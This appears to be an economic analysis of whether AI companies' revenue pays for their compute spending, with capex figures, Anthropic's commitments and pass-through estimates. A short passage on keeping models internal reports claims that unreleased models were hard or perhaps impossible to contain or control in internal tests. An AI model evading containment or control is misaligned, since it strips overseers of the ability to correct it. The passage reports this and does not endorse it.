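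Forethought's earlier and less formal *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* drew on work in progress by Halperin and Houlden, two of the later paper's four authors. It put the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Chip production is the closest of these to the revenue loop, since both add to the stock of compute. But the percentages are judgments about a world in which AI already does AI research, and the revenue loop has to work before then if it is to fund the progress that leads there.

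### Investment without investors

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of AI and the world economy that leaves out revenue as a source of finance. Each year, an imaginary planner divides all of the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also divides compute between training AI systems and running them to do people's work. Its goal is to maximize the value of people's consumption over all future years, counting later years for less.

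The planner buys more chips as long as the extra output they make possible later is worth more than the consumption people give up now. It can spend before there are any sales or other returns, and total world output is the only limit on its budget, so there is no pass-through in the sense of the two-equation model.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in its simulation was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. The figure is so high largely because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI take over much of their work. The simulation's planner counts that whole benefit, whereas an AI company would count only the part it expected to collect from customers before a rival released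 something better.

*GATE* does include some frictions. Adding capital quickly costs extra, and the extra cost rises with the square of the amount added. If the cost parameter is set to one year, for illustration, increasing the capital stock by half within a year costs 25 percent more than the capital itself, and doubling it costs 50 percent more. Similar penalties apply to compute. Users can also make the planner undervalue research, to represent companies that ignore how their discoveries benefit others.

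Another option makes the planner unsure how much work AI will be able to do. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* presents this as a way to study how investors' uncertainty holds back large early investments. The planner considers several possible curves relating compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. One reaches 100 percent, and the others follow it at first, then level off. The planner can rule out a curve only by training a model large enough to show that progress continues past the point where that curve flattens.

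The paper suggests that the planner's choices may be a reasonable forecast if the most important markets are competitive, apart from the problem of undervalued research. Golub is more cautious in *GATE review*, an outside assessment of the model, noting that it has no markets for research and development, so the planner's solution does not represent what a market would do. His reading seems better for anyone interested in AI companies' finances, because the simulation has no lenders who might refuse a loan, shareholders who might sell or competitors who might cut prices.

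Even with the option for uncertainty, a user cannot simulate the outcome that lenders fear most, in which investors spend trillions of dollars on automation that never comes. Epoch AI's researchers made the true curve always reach full automation because they wanted to study the economy's path towards it. A user can still simulate investors who were too cautious.

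## What does it mean that spending runs far ahead of revenue?

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital expenditure for 2026 to reach $720 billion to $740 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. In June 2026, customers were paying about $175 billion a year for generative AI, according to an estimate from the research firm Exponential View cited by You and Bye.

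The spending total depends on which companies it includes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and gets up to $828 billion. Exponential View also counts smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and gets about $848 billion, according to a summary of its findings in the newsletter Business Engineer, *The Shape of The AI Economy*. That is nearly five dollars of spending for each dollar of revenue. The investment bank Jefferies puts analysts' consensus forecast for 2027 spending by the four largest spenders at $1.04 trillion, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

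### Why five to one is misleading

Much of this money would have gone into data centres, warehouses and offices even without the AI boom. Exponential View estimates that about $535 billion of the $848 billion is above the earlier trend, which lowers the ratio of spending to revenue to about three to one. Companies also earn money from AI chips outside generative AI. Epoch AI cites estimates that Meta used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 to choose posts and advertisements, and any money this brings in counts as advertising revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of the company's ordinary cloud services.

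The equipment also lasts for years. About 65 percent of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. So it makes more sense to compare a year's revenue with that year's depreciation, the share of the equipment's cost that accountants assign to the year. In the first quarter of 2026, AI revenue outside China was $25 billion and depreciation on AI infrastructure was $21 billion, according to *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off*. Revenue exceeded depreciation for the second quarter in a row.

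But depreciation leaves out electricity, staff and interest. Exponential View's test is whether revenue is twice depreciation. It expects depreciation of about $111 billion in 2026, so revenue would have to be about $223 billion to pass, well above the June run rate.

Depreciation will also keep rising because so much of the equipment is new. If 60 percent of the $535 billion goes on chips that last six years and the rest on buildings and other equipment that last 14 years, the 2026 purchases add about $69 billion a year to depreciation. If companies buy evenly through the year, only half of that appears in the 2026 figure. Depreciation in 2027 would then be about $145 billion before any new purchases, and revenue would have to reach $290 billion to pass the same test. The required revenue would be lower if chips lasted eight years instead of six, and Nvidia's T4 chips are still rented out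 at that age.

Revenue is easy to count more than once. If a programmer pays $100 for Cursor, a coding app, about $60 of it goes to a model developer such as Anthropic, which passes about $30 on to a cloud company. The three companies report a total of about $190 in revenue, although the customer paid only $100. Exponential View counts only the $100. Other published totals measure different things. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. The larger figure includes spending on AI hardware, so it can't be used to judge whether revenue covers the cost of that hardware.

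### The $600 billion question

In June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital estimated that customers would have to spend $600 billion to justify one year's sales of Nvidia chips. He started with Nvidia's expected chip sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled that to include buildings, power and other data-centre costs, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50 percent margin. He saw no sign of revenue on that scale.

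*Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, by the economist Brad DeLong, puts Nvidia's chip sales at $81.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, Cahn's method gives about $1.3 trillion, a little over twice his original figure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate grew about 60-fold between the start of 2024 and October 2026. Since 2024, the gap has become much larger in dollars but much smaller as a multiple of revenue.

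Cahn's figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because companies can earn the money over the chips' whole working life. Over six years, $600 billion is $100 billion a year. The industry's revenue now exceeds that, though much of it comes from newer chips. The $1.3 trillion comes to about $218 billion a year, and companies will need additional revenue to cover the chips they buy in 2027.

### Anthropic's third quarter

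Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third because its costs grew faster than its revenue. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, Nolan reports, while operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

Without the $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. But compute costs also rose relative to revenue, from 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, to about 59 cents in the third. Roughly 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on extra compute. Anthropic's preferred measure of profit, which leaves out the donations and staff pay in shares, fell from 19 percent of revenue to 15 percent.

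Contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 51 percent instead of 47 percent, so they explain little of the slowdown from the second quarter's 144 percent. Even at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year.

Anthropic's loss is poor evidence that it has too much compute, because it relied on short-term contracts only while it waited for cheaper long-term capacity. It risks having too much later, when that capacity opens.

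### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $441 billion to $895 billion, although all of them come from versions of the same prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the broadest total.

| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
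| $441bn | The 70 percent of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully, October |
| $475bn or more | Cloud purchases | Kahn, October |
| $630bn | All seven contracts, including the parts it can cancel | Tully, October |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn, October |
| $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, including deals signed after September and leases that have not begun | EconoTimes, November |

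About $213.8 billion of the November total is for deals that Anthropic has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments. The November total excludes contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

A right to cancel can make a contract's guaranteed spending much smaller than its stated value. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's data centres, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.7 billion at any time. However, PitchBook (2026) estimates that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

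Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. According to Kahn, at the end of June they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. Almost all the revenue meant to pay for the compute must come from sales Anthropic has not yet made.

### The revenue needed to pay for them

The commitments are spread over almost two decades. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The revenue needed to meet them depends on the share of revenue spent on compute. The table uses Anthropic's shares for the second and third quarters of 2026.

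| Period | Average payment per year | Revenue needed per year at 48 cents | Revenue needed per year at 59 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70bn | $145bn | $118bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116bn | $242bn | $197bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30bn | $62bn | $51bn |

Payments in the early 2030s will probably be well above the $30 billion average, because many chip leases last only five years. These figures cover only the deals Anthropic has already made. If it keeps enlarging its training runs, it will sign more deals and need more revenue.

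Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic would need revenue to grow by about 23 percent a quarter to bring in $118 billion over the following 12 months, or by about 33 percent a quarter to bring in $145 billion. Both rates are slower than the third quarter's 47 percent, so the slowdown did not by itself make the next year's payments unaffordable.

Anthropic could even survive several years without growth. Suppose revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and costs other than compute stayed at about $22 billion, leaving out the donation charge. That would leave $46 billion a year for compute, and the total through the end of 2030 would fall about $250 billion short of the compute bills due by then. Anthropic's cash and credit at the end of September, plus the money from its November share sales, come to about $265 billion, just enough to cover that shortfall. Shareholders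 would pay for much of the compute through 2030, and almost nothing would be left for the next decade's bills. A company with the same contracts and less cash would run out of money much sooner.

### Why companies might spend this much

The companies may expect enough revenue to arrive before the equipment wears out. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculates how optimistic they would have to be. In the paper's model, a company adds equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that investors require. This amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so a jump in planned equipment reveals how large a jump in productivity the company expects. The plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle through 2027 imply that they expect AI to make their AI business about 2.7 times as productive.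 That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030.

This method cannot reveal a mistake, because it assumes that the investment will at least break even. But some of the companies' results fit the optimistic view. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries by outside suppliers, which suggests that the problem was supply, not demand. If companies like these are planning for future sales, disappointing revenue would lead them to lower their forecasts and order fewer chips. They would keep using the chips they had, and training runs would grow more slowly.

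Another possibility is that investors are betting that AI will transform the economy. An investment with a 15 percent chance of returning ten times the money, and nothing otherwise, has an expected gain of 50 percent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a related argument in 2024, quoted in *AI Capex Arms Race*: "The risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Wachter and Wachter also model this kind of bet. They assume that each year for two years, there is a 50 percent chance of another productivity jump as large as the one already under way. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to growth by 2030 and makes up 8 to 39 percent of the economy.

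Investors of this kind would worry less about weak sales than about a very large training run that produced a disappointing model. If most of the money comes from these investors, today's revenue does little to fund larger training runs, even if the runs eventually pay off. Some customers may also be betting on future systems. DeLong points out that nobody knows how many customers find present AI systems useful and how many are preparing for better ones.

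The industry could also be overbuilding, even if each company's plan looks sensible by itself. Suppose four companies each expect to win 40 percent of a $500 billion market. Together they build enough for $800 billion of sales, so at least some of them will sell less than they planned. Wachter and Wachter put AI investment at 2.4 percent of American GDP in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for telecommunications in the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than they could use for years. Fitzgerald finds that the four largest spenders' free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. Jefferies reports that lenders are demanding more compensation for risk, and Christopher Wood, a strategist at the bank, thinks the spending race may peak in 2026.

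The price of compute is the best evidence against overbuilding so far. Exponential View finds that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in mid-2025, amid fears of a glut, and then recovered to $2.40. Rents would not rise if large numbers of chips were idle. But this is evidence of demand only for the chips running in 2026. Developers had to order the far larger number due in 2028 before they could know what those chips would earn.

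If companies overbuilt and revenue then fell short, chip rents would fall, chip owners would take losses, and orders for new chips would drop sharply. But the existing chips would still work. A developer with cash and few commitments could rent them cheaply and enlarge its training runs for a while, much as internet companies used cheap telecommunications cable after the telecom crash. A developer bound by long contracts at the old prices would gain much less. So a collapse in AI investment might slow the growth of training runs only after a delay.

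Whether revenue catches up with spending depends heavily on how customers respond to lower prices. Exponential View estimates that a 10 percent price cut raises use by 12 to 18 percent, so falling prices have been increasing total revenue. If the same cut raised use by less than 10 percent, filling the new data centres would require price cuts that reduced revenue.

### How a wide gap can go with a strong link

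The size of the gap does not show how much revenue affects spending. Two companies could each earn $10 billion and spend $50 billion on compute. If the first always spends five times its revenue, a 10 percent rise in revenue adds 10 percent to its compute budget, a pass-through of 1. If the second has a patron who gives it $50 billion regardless of its revenue, its pass-through is 0.

Pass-through can even be well above 1 if investors extrapolate recent growth. Suppose a company's revenue was $5 billion last year and investors expect $10 billion this year. They assume it will keep doubling, so they forecast $80 billion three years from now. If this year's revenue is instead $9.5 billion, it has grown 1.9-fold, and three more years at that rate would bring it to about $65 billion. The 5 percent shortfall has lowered the forecast by 19 percent. If investors provide money in proportion to the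 forecast, pass-through is about 4.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, a small loss of confidence has a similar effect. Suppose capital receives a third of income, and companies lower their estimate of the chance of another productivity jump from 50 to 40 percent. The amount of equipment they want then falls by about 9 percent. A company that had planned to expand its stock from 100 to 150 units now stops at about 136, so it adds 36 units instead of 50, a cut of 28 percent.

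Investors seemed to respond to slower growth in late 2026. Google's parent company lost almost $500 billion of market value after its advertising growth slowed to the lowest rate in five quarters. Parekh notes that some investors were discussing a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion for Anthropic, down from $2 trillion, after it showed them its slower third quarter. Yet Oreskovic reports that Anthropic's shares sold above its proposed price range. Other news could have moved both valuations, and a change in a company's value need not change what it spends. Google's parent, for example, kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion in 2026.

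Signed contracts also delay spending's response to revenue. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. After bad news about revenue, a company can quickly cut the orders it has yet to make, but the chips already on order will keep arriving for years.

A strong reaction to one quarter's revenue would not make the loop equally strong. The pass-through of 4 arises because investors treat a 5 percent shortfall as a sign of slower growth for three more years. If they knew that an improvement had raised revenue by 5 percent without affecting later growth, they would raise their forecast by only 5 percent, and pass-through would be 1.

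## Would the money come without the revenue?

In January 2026 Friar published three years of figures showing OpenAI's compute and revenue growing at almost the same rate. She measured compute by the electric power, in gigawatts (GW), of the data centres OpenAI used.

| Year | Compute | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20bn |

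Over the two years, compute rose 9.5-fold and revenue about 10-fold, so compute rose about 0.98 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue (ln 9.5 ÷ ln 10). If revenue had caused all the growth in compute, pass-through would be about 1.

But the figures could look the same even if revenue had paid for none of the compute. Suppose a rich patron bought all of OpenAI's chips, OpenAI always used half of them to serve customers, and customers paid the same amount per chip every year. Revenue would rise in proportion to compute, even though pass-through would be 0. Friar herself believes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster, which would be causation from compute to revenue.

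Expectations of better models could also have driven both investment and revenue. In 2023, anyone impressed by GPT-4 could guess that better models would follow. Investors who made that guess paid for chips in advance, and customers paid for the models when they arrived. OpenAI must have ordered much of the compute it used in 2025 before it knew what it would earn that year.

The elasticity of compute with respect to revenue also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Between 2024 and 2025, it was 0.96 in gigawatts. It was about 1.15 in computing speed, which quadrupled because newer chips do more with the same power. In dollars it was 0.69, since OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4-fold while its revenue for the year rose 3.5-fold. The dollar figure is the most relevant because pass-through is about spending.

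Anthropic's history gives a similar elasticity, 0.61. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, and it spent more than ten times that on compute, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a summary of the prospectus on the Chinese site Huxiu. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was about 1,650 times the 2023 figure, and its annualized compute spending was about 92 times as high as in 2023, by Epoch AI's numbers. Investors' growing enthusiasm would push the elasticity up even if they ignored revenue, while the generous funding Anthropic had before it had many customers pushes it down.

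### Developers with other sources of money

Some developers barely depend on AI sales, and their budgets show how much compute developers can get without that revenue. The table lists their sources of money, their AI revenue, and Epoch AI's estimates of their compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Main sources of money | AI revenue run rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, customers | over $20bn | 1.74 million |
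| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising and other businesses | not published | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | Investors, customers | $9bn | 1.19 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Meta's advertising | not published | 1.00 million |
| xAI | Investors, later SpaceX | under $1bn | 0.62 million |

xAI's annualized revenue was below $1 billion before SpaceX bought it, according to You and Bye. OpenAI had at least 20 times the revenue but only 2.8 times the compute. If compute had been proportional to revenue, xAI would have had fewer than 90,000 H100-equivalents instead of 620,000. Across these two companies, the elasticity of compute with respect to revenue is at most 0.34 (ln 2.8 ÷ ln 20). Elon Musk's reputation and fortune probably explain much of the gap, and few other founders could have raised as much on so little revenue.

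Investors paid for xAI's chips when the company had little revenue from customers, but a company with fast-growing sales ended up using them. SpaceX later rented the first Colossus data centre to Anthropic, and InterCapital lists up to $45 billion of payments through May 2029 for that site and a second one, Colossus II. This is consistent with revenue playing a larger role, but it doesn't prove that xAI was short of money, because xAI may have moved its own training to newer chips.

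Google and Meta can pay for training from their existing businesses. Meta's laboratory had 84 percent as much compute as Anthropic, although Meta sold little access to its models. If AI sales had fallen by 10 percent that year, neither company would have had to cut its training budget. But both spend this money expecting a return, so they might have cut it anyway if weak sales had convinced them that AI was worth less. Their own funds are also limited. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, so Google too now needs to persuade outside financiers.

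High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to pick its trades, founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its chips. DeepSeek therefore didn't need customers to train its first models, and its pass-through was probably close to 0. But a hedge fund's profits are limited. A fund that manages $10 billion and charges a 1 percent fee plus a fifth of the gains would earn $500 million in a good year with gains of 20 percent. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

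Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is an even clearer example of funding without revenue. It had a $32 billion valuation but no product or revenue when Nvidia bought a stake, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion, on top of about $7 billion from earlier investors. The start-up expects the deal to multiply its compute tenfold within a year. Nvidia (2026) says it agreed to the partnership after getting rare access to the start-up's secret research, which served the purpose that sales figures serve in other funding rounds.

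Thinking Machines, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded, raised nearly $2 billion in a 2025 funding round. Investors valued the company at $10 billion, not counting their new money, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that it sells a tool for customizing models but is not trying to make money from its own first model. It has also agreed with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of AI systems, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Bets Billions on Murati's Vision* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, the deployment would cost about 19 times what the company raised in that round. Somebody else will have to pay for it, and will probably want the company to have customers at some point.

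These start-ups show that investors will put billions of dollars into AI research that earns little or nothing, but not that they would put in hundreds of billions. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $12 billion in total, while Anthropic raised more than $200 billion between February and November 2026. Part of the $12 billion also depends indirectly on AI revenue, because it came from Nvidia, which earned its money by selling chips to companies that expect AI sales. A start-up's own pass-through can therefore be 0 even though it would lose its funding if the whole industry's sales collapsed.

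### How budgets responded to surprises

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, almost $600 billion. DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best on many tests, apparently at a small fraction of the cost, and investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

AI companies did not cut their spending. Eight days later, Google's parent announced capital expenditure of about $75 billion for 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Meta kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion, then raised it in April to between $64 billion and $72 billion. At the end of March, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly twice that of the previous autumn.

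This shook confidence in chips, but AI revenue kept growing throughout, so it is weak evidence about pass-through. It does show that companies with large profits from other businesses can maintain their spending when share prices suddenly fall. Some executives may also have seen cheaper models as good news, because a lower price could bring in more customers.

Anthropic's revenue surge in 2026 is a better test, since few people had expected it.

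| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth in revenue | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute spending | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $10.0bn |
| Growth in compute spending | – | 67% | 79% |

Revenue jumped first, and compute spending caught up a quarter later. (The revenue growth rates are from CNBC, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Anthropic S-1*.) Anthropic probably didn't plan both long in advance, though a company that had could show the same pattern if its chips arrived late. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term contracts, more than the whole $4.4 billion increase in its compute spending, and it is unlikely to have planned to pay so much extra. Particle News also reports that rapid customer demand strained Anthropic's compute supply and led it to secure capacity from Amazon, Google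 and Broadcom and to rent Colossus.

From the first quarter to the third, compute spending rose about 0.85 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue. This is the best evidence that revenue causes spending on compute, although part of the extra compute was used to serve customers.

Investors also put in more money as revenue grew. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, when its run rate was about $14 billion, and $65 billion in May, when its run rate was $47 billion. The amount raised therefore grew by about 0.64 percent for each 1 percent of revenue growth. By November, the run rate was $68 billion and Anthropic had raised $118 billion in a single month, which makes the figure 0.87 percent for February to November. Both figures probably overstate the effect of revenue, because investors could see that the models had improved and might have offered more money for that reason even if sales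 had grown more slowly.

The reaction to the weaker third quarter was mild. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4 percent, because traders already knew that the company had been through a rough patch. Three weeks later, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). It also signed new compute deals after the quarter ended. These decisions suggest that sales growth does not determine investment from one quarter to the next. But revenue still grew 47 percent in three months, and the run rate rose sharply again in October. Nobody has yet seen how investors respond when a leading AI company's revenue falls.

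Companies can also plan to spend far more than they earn. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centres while earning about $13 billion a year, according to Fortune (2025), so the plan equalled more than a century of revenue at that rate. Two months later, Friar wrote that OpenAI commits capital in stages "against real demand signals". On her account, OpenAI bases the size of its headline plan on its hopes, then uses sales to decide how much of the plan to carry out. Pass-through could then be low when a company announces a plan and much higher when it decides whether to approve each later stage.

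### Keeping the best models inside the company

A company could stop selling its most capable models and use them only for its own research. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing this. More than two dozen sources told her that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult or perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others think the companies should stop training new ones.

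OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had delayed pre-training, the initial stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a weaker commitment, in which Anthropic is prepared to slow the pace of development only if the rest of the industry does the same.

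Anthropic already plans to rely heavily on AI for its own research. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. Anthropic's engineers already shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing that its next models may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic said no existing model had crossed that threshold. It also said it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and is considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control of development.

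Internal use like this can improve models, but it brings in no cash. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. The chips that run these agents cannot serve customers at the same time. Heavy internal use therefore increases the money a company needs from elsewhere, at least until the agents' work saves enough to offset their cost.

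Suppose Anthropic stopped all sales in October 2026, honoured its existing compute contracts and kept its other costs at $22 billion a year. Judging by its accounts, its cash, credit and the proceeds of its November share sales, about $265 billion in all, would run out around the end of 2028. If it instead kept increasing its compute spending fourfold a year, the money would last about 19 months. That is long enough to train another generation or two of models, and might matter a great deal if AI research were accelerating quickly.

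A company that withheld only its newest models would keep some revenue. At the rates Zhang and colleagues estimate for frozen models, a developer that stopped improving its public models while its rivals kept improving theirs would lose about 60 percent of its revenue in a year, even if the market tripled. If all the developers of private models froze their products together, each one's revenue would still grow by about 77 percent in such a market. Both figures probably overstate the losses, because OpenRouter's customers switch so easily. Still, a company clearly risks much more by holding back alone than by doing so in agreement with its rivals.

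Mills describes a compromise in which a company keeps its most capable models inside and gives outsiders access to them through products for business, science or mathematics. The company would still have revenue to fund training, but from a different product. In an early example of something similar, High-Flyer made money by trading with machine-learning models it did not sell, and some of that money paid for DeepSeek's chips.

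Investors might replace part of the lost revenue. Besides Safe Superintelligence, they have backed several start-ups built around AI that improves AI, with rounds of $650 million, $300 million and $50 million (The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*). These rounds total $1 billion, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. If a company kept its models secret, investors would also lose their easiest way to check its claims, which is to see whether customers will pay. OpenAI counts "visibility into demand" among the benefits of wider adoption.

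Internal use could therefore keep AI research going for a few years at a company that already has a lot of cash. It probably could not pay for training runs that keep growing several-fold a year unless investors became willing to supply hundreds of billions of dollars without seeing sales.

### A range for pass-through

No study has measured pass-through directly. The ranges below are judgements about how much a developer's compute spending would change two to three years after a lasting 1 percent change in AI revenue, if everyone's view of future progress stayed the same.

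| Developers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Google, Meta and xAI | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five, weighted by compute | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The low figure for OpenAI and Anthropic applies if investors ignore the extra revenue. An extra 1 percent of revenue in 2025 would have brought OpenAI $131 million, leaving about $63 million after the cost of serving customers. Spending all of that on compute would have raised its $16.3 billion cloud bill by about 0.4 percent. Some of the money would go to staff and marketing, so 0.3 percent is more realistic. The high figure is close to the growth in Anthropic's fundraising relative to its revenue from February to November 2026, and is based on the assumption that revenue alone drove investors' response. The central figure is near the two companies' spending elasticities, 0.69 and 0.61, on the assumption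 that the biases in those numbers roughly cancel out.

Anthropic's unspent cash is the strongest reason to think that 0.6 is too high. A company with $265 billion available can order every chip its suppliers will sell it, so another $1 billion of revenue may stay in the bank. But investors gave it that much in large part because of its revenue, and it has already promised suppliers several times that sum. Pass-through could also exceed 0.9 if investors took the extra revenue as a sign of faster future growth, but the definition used here excludes that response.

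The figures for Google, Meta and xAI are low because these companies have other sources of money, but above zero because managers and shareholders still want a return. The weighted figure implies that if AI sales across the industry were permanently 10 percent lower, the five developers would spend about 3 or 4 percent less on new compute.

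## How much does better reliability add to revenue?

A new model can earn more through new capabilities, meaning it does things no earlier model could do. It can also earn more through better reliability, such as getting a task right nine times in ten when its predecessor got it right half the time.

Two AI agents can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. Suppose each succeeds on half of its attempts at a set of tasks. The steady agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest, while the erratic agent has an even chance on every task. If both try each task five times, the steady agent completes the same 50 percent of the tasks every time. The erratic agent completes 97 percent of the tasks at least once, but only 3 percent all five times. A customer who learns which tasks the steady agent can do can stop checking its work on them, but has to check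 everything the erratic agent does.

Real models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate was 50 percent, and perfect reliability would have raised that to 67 percent. Raising it further would have required new capability. METR runs each task six times, and an agent with a 90 percent success rate has a 53 percent chance of succeeding all six times. So GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it seemed to have mastered.

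### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step can fail independently, and a single error makes the task fail. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes about 67 percent of such tasks (0.98²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it completes about 82 percent.

The same arithmetic gives the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it as

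number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

where p is the success rate per step and s is the success rate the customer wants for the whole task. An agent with 98 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task, and one with 99 percent accuracy has an even chance at 69 steps. If the customer wants 80 percent success, the limits are 11 and 22 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task in both cases. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, so a tiny gain per step could be worth a lot if an agent's value also depends on how long a task it can finish.

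Steps are not really independent, though. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Almost all the models could do one step perfectly, but even the best model in that test had less than a 50% chance of getting through the 15th turn without a mistake. When the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones, later answers got worse, so one mistake made the next more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not.

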